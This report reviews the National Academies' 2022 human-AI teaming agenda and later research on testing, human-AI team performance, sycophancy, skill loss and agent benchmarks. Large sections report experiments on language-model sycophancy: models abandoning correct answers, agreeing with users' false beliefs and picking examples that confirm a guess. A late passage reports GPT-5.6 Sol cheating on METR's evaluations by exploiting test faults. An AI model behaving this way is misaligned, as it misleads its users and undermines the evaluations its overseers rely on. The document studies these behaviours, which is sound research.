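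The committee wanted mixed teams to develop AI systems, with expertise in computer science, human factors, systems engineering and the social side of technology. A computer scientist might make planning software more accurate by having it consider more data, while a human-factors specialist might notice that the delay leaves the officer no time to check the answer. The committee thought specialists too often worked separately and that few academic programmes trained people in more than one of these fields. It asked in Research Objective 10-3 how mixed teams could work well together.

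These teams would need testbeds, which are simulated or real settings for experiments. The National Academies recommended modular testbeds that people could use remotely and in which researchers could replace one dataset or algorithm without rebuilding the rest. The committee thought simulation was suitable for basic research but would miss important problems unless it included some of the uncertainty of real operations. It suggested disaster management as a realistic substitute for military operations.

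### Testing a system again and again

The Department of Defense usually tests a technology during development and again in operational conditions once it is mature. The committee thought this worked for software that always behaves the same way but would not for systems containing AI. Developers update the code in these systems continually, and a small change can have unexpected effects.

An AI system can also become less reliable even if its code doesn't change. In concept drift, the relationship between the system's inputs and the correct outputs changes over time. For example, a system that learned to find targets in images of one region may do badly in another where vehicles and buildings look different. The National Academies found that the department had no process for regularly checking for this or for warning operators that a system no longer suited their task.

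The committee recommended an AI maintenance workforce, comparable to aircraft maintenance crews. These workers would look after the data, check the system's accuracy, decide when to retrain it and work with the testers. Users and supervisors would record the system's strange or wrong behaviour in a shared incident file. The committee also wanted users to try each software update before its release, particularly when it changed the information on the display or the system's behaviour.

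Repeated testing takes a lot of work. Suppose testers want good evidence that a system fails seriously in less than 1 percent of cases. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 cases in a row without a serious failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Such a run is therefore fairly strong evidence, provided that the cases are independent and resemble real use. But strictly, it applies only to the version tested. If the system were updated every two weeks, testers would need 7,800 cases a year, and those involving people take the longest.

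In Research Objective 10-7, the committee limited routine testing after deployment to "meaningful software changes" and changes in the environment, and acknowledged that someone still had to define "meaningful". The definition matters because a developer could avoid most of the tests by classing most updates as minor.

This demand also conflicts with agile development, in which programmers deliver software every few weeks. The committee welcomed the speed of agile methods and their responsiveness to users, but warned that programmers may never develop a clear view of the whole system. It cited a proposal for a "sprint 0", in which the team studies the work and its users before writing the first version. That would take time at the start, when misunderstandings about users' needs are easiest to correct.

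A hasty release can also do lasting damage. Jason Wong, a researcher at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, has described military users who immediately distrusted a poorly tested AI prototype. Their use of it did not recover over two weeks, despite several software patches.

### The over-promise rate

In Research Objective 2-3, the National Academies proposed the over-promise rate, the share of relevant situations in which a system falls short of what its users have come to expect. Accuracy alone would not reveal how often this happens.

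The committee wanted the share of situations in which an AI system disappoints its users to be close to zero. If officers use an AI planner in 50 situations and it disappoints them in 10, the rate is 10/50 = 0.20. The committee compared a simple watch with a smartwatch. People trust the simple watch because it tells the time and they expect nothing else of it. The committee contrasted these limited expectations with marketing that raises expectations to win funding or sales.

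The example of the watch also exposes a weakness, since a product that promises almost nothing can have an excellent over-promise rate. A supplier could improve the planner's rate in several ways without improving the planner:

- It could lower expectations. If it told officers not to rely on the planner for mountain routes, and 4 of the 10 disappointments concerned such routes, the rate would fall to 6/50 = 0.12.
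- It could count more easy situations. Adding 150 trivial tasks that the planner always completes would reduce the original rate to 10/200 = 0.05.
- It could count kinds of failure instead of individual failures. If the 10 disappointments were all of one kind, and the 50 situations covered 25 kinds, the rate would be 1/25 = 0.04.

The first change might be honest and useful, because officers would know when to plan a route themselves. The other two would only hide the problem. The committee's definition of the rate allows the third, because it refers to the "number and variety" of situations without explaining how to combine them. An independent tester would have to set the expectations and the list of situations beforehand, and report the rate together with how much useful work the system does. The rate also weights every disappointment equally, so a late fuel estimate counts as much as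 a route into enemy fire.

### Time to resolve uncertainty

An accurate answer is useless if it arrives after the decision has to be made. Research Objective 2-2 concerns the time an AI system takes to resolve uncertainty about the situation, its own role or the plan. The committee suggested dividing that time by the time available for the decision and keeping the ratio as low as possible.

Suppose an AI system takes 12 seconds to identify a radar contact. If an officer has 60 seconds to respond, the ratio of the system's time to the time available is 12/60 = 0.20, and she has 48 seconds left. If she has only 15 seconds, the ratio is 12/15 = 0.80, and she has 3 seconds left, so she can hardly do more than accept the system's answer. In a footnote, the National Academies put the highest acceptable ratio at "much less than 1.0" but gave no exact figure.

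A more exact limit follows from how long the person needs. Let *T* be the time available and *h* the time the officer needs to check the answer and act. The system must finish within *T* − *h*, so the ratio can be no higher than

1 − *h*/*T*.

If she needs 20 seconds, the limit is 0.67 when she has 60 seconds and 0.33 when she has 30. When she has 20 seconds or less, no system is fast enough to leave her time for a proper check. A single limit would therefore be too strict for slow decisions or too loose for fast ones.

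A developer could lower the ratio by making the system label the contact sooner. If it did so after 3 seconds, the ratio with 60 seconds available would fall from 0.20 to 0.05. But if the early labels were right 70 percent of the time and the later ones 95 percent, the faster system would make six times as many errors. The developer could also lower the ratio by starting the clock only once the sensor data had arrived, assuming that officers have more time than they do, or averaging over many easy contacts. To prevent this, testers would have to start the clock at the first sign of the contact, count an answer as a resolution only if it is right, and report the hardest cases separately.

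The over-promise rate depends on what people expect, and the time ratio depends on the situation, so neither can be calculated from the system's software alone. That makes them harder to calculate than accuracy but closer to what the committee cared about. In Research Objective 10-8, the committee also wanted researchers to agree on methods for measuring trust, understanding and the quality of explanations, because the many competing questionnaires made studies hard to compare.

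### The objectives and their timetable

The final chapter of the report arranges all 57 objectives by subject. The National Academies list them as follows:

| Subject | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Team effectiveness | 4 |
| Team processes | 2 |
| Situation awareness | 7 |
| Transparency and explainability | 9 |
| Interaction | 9 |
| Trust | 6 |
| Human and AI bias | 5 |
| Training | 6 |
| Human-systems integration, measures and testing | 9 |

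The committee also divided the work into near-term (1–5 years), mid-term (6–10 years) and far-term (11–15 years) objectives. Counting from publication in 2022, these periods are 2023–2027, 2028–2032 and 2033–2037. The near-term objectives cover the most basic needs and those that researchers could address most readily, and the later objectives are more advanced.

Among the training objectives, the committee put developing training content and testing traditional methods in the near term. Designing training platforms spans the near term and mid-term. Calibrating people's expectations and building trust are mid-term objectives, presumably because researchers need courses and platforms before they can study how training affects expectations and trust.

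The order makes sense for research, but less so for the people who receive AI systems first. Air Force operators were already using AI aids in exercises in 2025, three years before the period in which the committee expected research on calibrating their expectations.

The timetable only partly meets Mark Draper's request for an order of priority. The National Academies replied that it was "not possible to fully prioritize" the objectives because all of them were important. A timetable that assigns dozens of objectives to the same few years is little help to a research manager with money for five projects.

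### The Navy's five priorities

The US Navy made such a choice at a workshop at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific. It brought together 23 specialists in human factors and computer science from universities, industry and government, along with three serving sailors. They were to turn the National Academies' objectives into specific pieces of work that could support proposals and funding, and to sort these by what the Navy needed and how difficult they were. They settled on five priorities, each of which closely matches an objective in the 2022 report:

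| Period | Navy priority | Matching objective |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | Measures of how effective a human-AI team is | 2-1 |
| Near-term | Testbeds for human-AI teams | 10-7 |
| Mid-term | Sharing tasks between people and AI systems | 6-1 |
| Far-term | AI systems that are aware of their human teammates | 4-5 |
| Far-term | Mixed teams to develop human-AI teams | 10-3 |

None of the five comes from the chapters on transparency, trust, bias or training. The participants may still have thought those subjects important, since researchers need measures and testbeds to study any of them. They recognised that they would first have to decide what to measure and why. They complained that researchers lacked open, easily reconfigured testbeds and a shared collection of realistic problems to use in them.

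The participants placed mixed development teams last, in the far term, partly because they would be hard for the Navy to organise. This is odd, because the National Academies committee wanted such teams to develop AI systems from the beginning. If the Navy builds its testbeds and chooses its measures first, it may do so without the mix of specialists the committee thought necessary.

### Training research at Sonalysts

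Sonalysts, an American company, began a project on the training objectives. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) cites the National Academies' report as its starting point and reprints the report's timetable for training research. The researchers planned to build an unclassified simulation that required the same kind of teamwork as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and asked people with experience of military command what it should contain.

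They invited 13 of the company's employees, and 12 completed the survey. The respondents thought the simulation did not have to copy a military operation, as long as teams had to process a lot of incoming data and make complex decisions. They wanted it to support several connected teams and communication by voice, by text and in person.

The survey also showed that the military's plans were unsettled. When McCarthy and colleagues asked how teams in the new command system were organised, five of the twelve respondents gave some version of "I don't know". Another five described a grid with domains such as sea and air along one side and functions such as intelligence along the other. Realistic training is hard to design for a team whose structure experienced officers cannot describe. The sample is small and comes from one company, so the survey is better for collecting ideas than for showing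 what the military as a whole thinks.

For a second report, also titled *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), the company consulted leading researchers at universities and government laboratories. Several people across the two surveys advised it to look at existing testbeds instead of building another one. According to the third report, again titled *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), this advice surprised the company, which then reviewed the available testbeds. The advice should not have been entirely unexpected, because the National Academies committee had suggested in Research Objective 9-4 that existing video games be adapted instead of starting from nothing.

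In *TG of the Month*, a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society feature, Asiala and McCarthy again explicitly linked their Sonalysts project to the study that the Air Force had requested. The project's early products were surveys and a review of testbeds rather than a tested course.

### A French-led testbed for pilots

Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues built a testbed called STAR-SKY to study how a pilot and an AI system could share control of an aircraft (*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, 2026). The group includes researchers from the defence company Thales, the French air force academy's research centre and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They addressed two of the Navy's five priorities, testbeds and task sharing, and traced these priorities to the National Academies' study. The paper cites a panel discussion on human-AI teaming by the Academies' Board on Human-Systems Integration,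 but not the 2022 report itself.

Participants fly a simulated Rafale fighter. They have to strike several ground targets, refuel in the air after the second strike, and avoid missiles and forbidden airspace. In a pilot study, Paul and colleagues compared flights with no assistance, flights with an autopilot that the participant could switch on, and flights in which an AI system recommended taking over and the participant could accept or refuse. They reported these averages:

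| Measure | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Mission time (minutes) | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Reported workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The results favour the AI system, but they are weak evidence. Paul and colleagues gave neither the number of participants nor any statistical test. Each participant flew six sessions, listed as no assistance, autopilot and AI recommendations, then the same three again. If they flew in that order, the AI session came last in each set of three, when participants had more practice. The mission also stayed almost the same throughout. A fairer comparison would vary the order between participants.

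The pilot study also did not report what happened when the AI system gave a bad recommendation, so it shows only that people may do better with AI help when that help works. The committee's main concern was whether people could notice when the system failed and take over. Researchers could use the testbed to study this by planting some errors.

### Air Force exercises with battle-management aids

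The Air Force has tested AI aids for command staff in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In a June 2025 DASH exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, the 805th Combat Training Squadron used software that helped operators work out which actions against a threat were possible, permissible and desirable.

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' technical committee on human-machine teaming described the results in its 2025 review for Aerospace America. The committee reported a sevenfold reduction in average decision time. It said operators also dealt with significantly more problems and produced better solutions, but gave no figures for either.

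A reduction of this size could be very valuable. If a crew had ten minutes to respond to a threat and needed seven to decide, a sevenfold reduction would leave it nine minutes instead of three to act or reconsider. But the review did not give the decision times, the number of crews or how often their decisions were wrong. Operators can also decide faster by accepting the software's suggestions without checking them. To rule this out, the Air Force would have to report how many bad suggestions the operators rejected, as well as their decision times.

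In July 2025, the Air Force also tested the uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie alongside crewed fighters, whose pilots managed uncrewed aircraft in simulated combat. Aerospace America gave no measurements of the pilots' performance. It reported that an Air Force doctrine note of April 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*, made human-machine teaming the service's approach to using AI, to amplify what its personnel can do.

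The Navy workshop, the Sonalysts project and STAR-SKY are better evidence of the report's influence than the exercises and the doctrine, because the people involved said their questions came from the report. The exercises and the doctrine fit the committee's view that people and AI systems should work as teams, but the review does not mention the National Academies, and the Air Force was interested in the idea before it commissioned the report.

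### Money and completion

The National Academies name a contract with the Wright Brothers Institute, under a subcontract to the Air Force Research Laboratory, as the study's source of funding. The contract paid for the committee's work, not for the research it recommended. Sonalysts described its project as an internal initiative, and the Navy workshop was meant to prepare proposals for funding, so neither is evidence that the Air Force paid for work on any of the objectives.

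Progress is also hard to judge because the committee gave each objective a time frame but no budget, responsible office or test of completion. Paul and colleagues, who wrote that they wanted to advance the Navy's agenda, have built a testbed for fighter pilots. Research Objective 10-7 does not specify whether one such testbed is enough or whether the Air Force would also need one for command staff.

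## Experiments on people working with language models, 2023–2026

The committee based its claims about people mostly on work with autopilots, alarms and expert systems. Researchers have since asked similar questions about people using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a typical experiment, the model gives advice and the person makes the final decision, much as the committee expected commanders to do.

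### Whether people and AI systems do better together

The committee doubted the common assumption that a person and an AI system do better together than either alone. Testing this requires measuring the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together on the same task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that did this. The experiments covered many kinds of AI system, most of which did not generate text or images. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combinations.

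The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If the scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

People with AI help did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a *g* of −0.23. On the test above, the help would add 6.4 points to a person's score and still leave the pair 2.3 points below whichever of them was better alone. The loss was far from uniform:

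| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (*g*) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than the AI system | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI system better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In a decision task, people chose from a fixed set of options, for example when judging whether a review was genuine. In a creation task, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 results came from them, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

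Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks divide more naturally between a person and an AI system. A person can supply the idea for a report and leave the routine paragraphs to the software. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI system each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the job in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 in those experiments was not statistically significant.

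The method makes gains slightly harder to find. Each experiment's standard was the higher of two scores, people alone or the AI system alone, and when those scores are close, the higher one is partly luck. This is unlikely to explain the large loss in experiments where the AI system was stronger.

### Results with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI. Earlier experiments had produced mixed results on whether it helps. The researchers cite Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 field experiment on consultants as part of this evidence.

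AI agents did most of the work of the new review, searching for papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. They will keep adding papers as journals publish them. By October 26, 2026, the review covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

As before, people with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The confidence interval for the second figure (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps the earlier one, so the loss has not clearly grown. Without eight unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to *g* = −0.20.

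Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI system alone. The other 397 could show that AI helps people, but not whether the AI system would have done better without them. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced.

AI help raised people's performance by a wide margin when the AI system was better than they were, but not when they were better than the AI system. If this holds, stronger models will help people more. In the 2024 analysis, however, people working with an AI system that was better than they were did worse than the system alone. A planning officer's results could therefore improve every year while the performance case for involving her grew weaker. This would not affect the committee's ethical case for human authority.

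The other result is that combinations did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of a task, whether measured against people alone (*p* = 0.005) or against the better of the two (*p* = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments. They tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with divided work may have differed from the others in other ways.

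The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an AI system from a different developer checked another 30. The second system agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83 percent of those about full papers. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose numbers it examined. If one paper in ten contained such an error, the chance of 30 clean papers would be

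0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

The true rate is therefore probably below one in ten, if the checking system would have detected an error. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller than 0.53.

The overall result matches the National Academies committee's expectation that putting people and AI systems together would not automatically improve performance. The two analyses do not test the committee's four conditions, because they did not group experiments by whether people understood the system, trusted it appropriately and could control it in time. The conditions also do not cover which partner is stronger, the factor that mattered most in the 2024 results.

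### Choosing when to follow the advice

Vaccaro and colleagues described an experiment in which people worked with equally accurate AI systems on different tasks. The researchers who ran it used the same interface and recruited people from the same pool, but people were much better at one task than at the other:

| Task | People alone | AI system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
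| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people would have scored 73 percent if they had accepted every answer the AI system gave. They scored 69 percent because too many of the answers they overruled were correct. In the bird task, people scored nine points higher with the system than without it.

If people's mistakes on the reviews had been independent of the system's, both would have been wrong in 0.45 × 0.27, or about 12 percent, of the cases, and at least one would have been right in the other 88 percent. A person who always knew which answer to trust would then have scored 88 percent instead of 69. The same calculation for the birds gives 95 percent, so people came close to the limit there.

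Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system, which would explain the difference. If they are right, people would be poor checks on a system that outperforms them, because those who most need its advice would be the worst at spotting its errors.

Designers have tried to help by having the system state its confidence or explain its answer. In the 2024 analysis, neither significantly changed how well the combination performed. In the newer analysis of generative AI, people gained more from AI help when it came with an explanation (*p* = 0.002). This does not show that explanations helped them reject bad advice, because an explanation can also raise scores merely by persuading people to follow the AI, as in Lai and Tan's experiment.

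Persuasion is a particular concern with language models because they write fluently even when they are wrong. The National Academies warned that people can trust expert-sounding language whatever its content, but in 2022 a designer had to build that language into a system for a particular profession. A language model can imitate the vocabulary of almost any profession, so users cannot take that vocabulary as a sign of expertise.

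The committee anticipated these difficulties only in general terms, in its warnings about explanations and calibrated trust. It left open how a system should express its confidence and listed this among the questions in Research Objective 4-3. The 2024 result suggests that adding a confidence figure to the advice is not enough by itself, at least with the mostly older systems in that analysis.

### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

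A language model may also change its answer to suit the user, agreeing with them or praising them at the expense of the truth. Researchers call this sycophancy. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust models according to how people rate the answers, and people tend to like agreement.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites several measurements of sycophancy in language models. Fanous and colleagues found that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 percent of cases after the user disagreed. Wang and colleagues found that when a user merely stated a wrong belief, models agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time on average.

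Batista and Griffiths argued that such agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational person. They used Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. A person forms a guess from some evidence and tells the chatbot, which then supplies an example that fits the guess. She treats the example as fresh evidence about the world, although the chatbot chose it because of her guess.

Suppose she is trying to discover a rule for sets of three numbers and has seen 2-4-6. She thinks two rules equally likely: "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". Suppose also that one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two. She guesses the first rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. Such a set is certain under the first rule and has a one-in-ten chance under the second, so her belief in the first rule should rise to

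0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

After another example of the same kind, it would be 0.99. If the true rule is "any even numbers", she is now almost certain of a wrong rule. An example drawn at random from the true rule would have exposed the mistake nine times out of ten.

Now imagine a large group of people who start with the same even odds. Half state the first rule, receive a fitting example and end with a belief of 0.91. The other half state the second rule and receive a random set of even numbers. In nine cases out of ten this set rules out the first rule, and in the tenth it happens to go up by two and raises their belief in the first rule to 0.91. The group's average belief in the first rule is

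0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0) ≈ 0.5,

exactly where it began. Batista and Griffiths proved this for any set of rules. Individuals grow more certain, but as a group they come no closer to the truth.

They tested the idea on 557 people recruited online. Each person saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and then received new sets of numbers from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, over three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. The researchers gave the model different instructions for different groups, and this share of each group found the rule:

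| What the chatbot did | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sets that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Gave sets that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Followed its normal behaviour | 5.9% |

People who used the normal chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. The fivefold gap between random examples and the normal chatbot is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between the normal chatbot and contradicting examples is much weaker (*p* = 0.043).

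The harm came from the choice of examples. Praise does not seem to have caused it, since more people found the rule with the chatbot that praised them than with the normal one. A model might choose examples that resemble the user's guess even if it has no tendency to please. The task lasted only about five minutes and gave people no other source of evidence. More people dropped out of the group with random examples than out of the others, and if those who struggled were the most likely to leave, that group's success rate is somewhat too high.

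One way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to have her decide before she sees the AI system's advice. The experiment implies that, if the system is a language model, she should also avoid telling it her decision. If an intelligence officer tells the model that she expects an attack from the north and then asks for relevant reports, it may give her the ones that support her view. It would be better for her to write down her view, ask a neutral question and then compare the model's answer with what she wrote.

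### Flattery in a wider range of decisions

Most people ask chatbots about matters where the model can add something. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, forecasting the stock market, giving to a stranger and supporting a public policy. They took almost all the decisions from earlier research, so they could not choose only those likely to produce an effect.

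Each participant faced ten decisions. They first indicated which way they were leaning, for example toward sending a stranger little money or a lot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, chat with an ordinary language model, or chat with one instructed to be more flattering. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean toward giving little should give even less after the chat, and those who lean toward giving a lot should give more.

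The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and its tone was more flattering than critical in all 30 kinds of decision. Yet the chats brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect was statistically significant in ten kinds of decision, and the two sides moved significantly apart in only one.

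Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome. About 82 percent expected the chats to drive people further apart, and only 10 percent expected them to bring people together as much as they did.

The more flattering model was 59 points more likely to give supporting arguments. It reduced disagreement between people less than the ordinary model did, but they did not disagree more than if they had decided alone. Flattery therefore had some influence, but the rest of the advice outweighed it. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary model improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Its advice favoured their side but still included facts and objections they had overlooked.

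This probably explains why the two experiments had such different results. In the number game, the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence, and they depended on the person's guess. In the wider experiment, the model had information about investing or public policy that did not depend on what the person had said. Flattery is most dangerous where the model has little independent information, such as when an officer asks whether her reading of an enemy's plan makes sense.

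Personal disputes may be another such case, because the model gets only one side's account. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in all. Some read a flattering or a neutral reply to an imagined dispute, and others discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers compared it with a model they had made less flattering, so the result does not show whether people would have done better without a chatbot.

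Researchers disagree about whether users want to be flattered. Participants in the dispute experiments trusted the flattering model more, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings can be true if people like some agreement but grow suspicious of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models flattered about as much as the ordinary model in the experiment, and flattery did not steadily increase in newer models.

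The committee did not predict that AI systems would flatter their users, although it came close in places. In Research Objective 8-1, it stated that human and AI biases can feed into each other, which describes a chatbot that repeats a person's guess back to her as evidence. It also noted that people tend to trust whatever makes them feel good. But its chapter on bias traces AI bias to the data, the designers' choices and the interpretation of results, none of which covers a system whose answer changes with the opinion of the person asking.

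The committee recommended research on explanations that adapt to the recipient's beliefs, knowledge and emotional state, and on AI systems that predict a person's biases and respond to them. A flattering system would need the same abilities. A system with such a model of an officer could use it to challenge her or to agree with her. By 2025 researchers on human-AI teams had begun to treat flattery as a problem for their field. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, warn that an overly accommodating AI teammate can give people false confidence.

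### What people can do once the help is gone

To find out what people learn while working with AI, researchers have to test them again without it. Results measured only with AI help cannot show whether people are getting better at the task or handing over the part that would have taught them something.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles unaided before and after a phase in which some could ask for simulated AI help. They used the help more when it cost them less. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final unaided phase. The loss seemed to depend on how people used the help, and was linked to using it in place of their own reasoning.

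Participants chose whether to ask for help, so the result is weaker evidence than random assignment would give. People who were already struggling may have asked more often. The first phase measured each person's starting ability, but a person can start well and still find the later puzzles hard. The experiment also covers only short-term learning.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues put the conclusion of their 2025 study of high school mathematics in its title, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which AI help often improved people's immediate work while their later unaided ability stayed the same or fell. The outcome varied a great deal with how the help was designed.

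People could plausibly gain skill if they use AI to support their practice. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce limits on AI use, so two programmers can submit equally good work there but differ greatly in what they can do without AI. Yao compared the users' records with the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person.

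The patterns fit the idea that the qualifying rounds admit programmers who use AI alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. But Yao observed these programmers rather than assigning them to different ways of using AI, so the most talented or motivated may have chosen to keep practising. The records suggest that heavy AI use and high skill can go together, but they do not establish that AI produced the skill.

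Employers may have trouble noticing a loss of skill as it happens. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that records of AI use mostly capture what people do with abilities they already have. Suppose an air operations centre finds that its officers finish plans twice as fast with a language model. If most of them learned to plan by hand, they can still recognise a bad plan. A few years later, the centre would record the same speed with newer officers who had never planned by hand approving the model's work. It would have to test some of them without the model to find out whether they could also recognise a bad plan.

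The committee predicted this result more directly than any other result with language models. It warned that the more advanced automation becomes, the less likely people are to have the manual skills they need when they take over from it. It also asked, in Research Objective 6-9, how the design of a human-AI team affects the skills people keep. With language models, the skill at risk is often reasoning, which people also need to notice that the system has failed.

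## Supervising language-model agents, 2023–2026

In the experiments described so far, a language model gave advice and a person decided what to do with it. A language-model agent also acts, using tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. A programmer can ask one to fix a bug and return half an hour later to find that it has read the code, changed several files and run the tests. Her work is then more like overseeing an autopilot, the kind of work the committee's evidence covered best.

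### The committee's picture of AI

The committee wanted people in charge partly because it saw four limits in AI. AI was brittle, meaning it did badly in situations unlike its training. It struggled to recognise objects in noisy surroundings and to process ordinary language. Its training data could give it biases that nobody noticed. It also had no model of cause and effect, so it could not predict events or simulate the results of its own actions. The committee concluded that AI would be inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future.

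ARC-AGI-3 tests brittleness fairly directly, using two-dimensional puzzle games in which the player has to work out how each new game behaves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent. It used the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it keep notes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features, and needed about half as many actions per level as people did. A system that could handle only what its training covered would be unlikely to do so well.

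The gap between the two scores matters to anyone who has to learn a system's limits. OpenAI had found a similar gap with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes letting the model retain its earlier reasoning and condense its record of the game. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. An operator who had learned what the model could do with one harness would have been badly wrong about what it could do with the other.

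Puzzle games present a more limited kind of novelty than combat, where an enemy commander may respond differently to the same move. Live Science reports that ARC Prize's organisers do not treat the scores as proof of general intelligence, because the games are closed and deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect.

Agents do much worse on long professional tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark published in November 2026, covers eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12 percent. According to Tamindir's Turkish article *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, agents had up to eight hours per task and in finance had to find what they needed among thousands of files. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores. Companies that sell training data wrote the tasks,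 so they may have had an interest in making them hard. The low scores do not show that people would do better, but they do suggest that nobody should accept an agent's work on such tasks without reading it.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can handle. Its time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cites a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, one of its own models. This is impressive, but half the time is a low standard for a military operation. If a mission needed three such tasks in a row, and one failure ruined it, the chance of success would be

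0.5³ ≈ 0.13.

A supervisor who caught and repaired 60 percent of the failures would raise the chance of completing each task to 0.8, and the chance of completing the mission to 0.8³, or about 0.51. The 60 percent figure is only illustrative, but the example shows why a human supervisor can still be useful when the agent is good at the work.

Horizons have since become harder to interpret. METR (2026) found in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as exploiting faults in the test. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), again describes capabilities as both improving and getting harder to measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI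 are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites OpenAI's figures on its own research work, where the length of task that its models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

The claim about cause and effect has held up less well than the one about brittleness. A player who solves an unfamiliar game in few moves has to find out what each move does and plan accordingly. Researchers can still argue about whether a model that does this has a causal model. But the committee's practical conclusion, that AI could not simulate the effects of its actions, is no longer tenable as a general statement.

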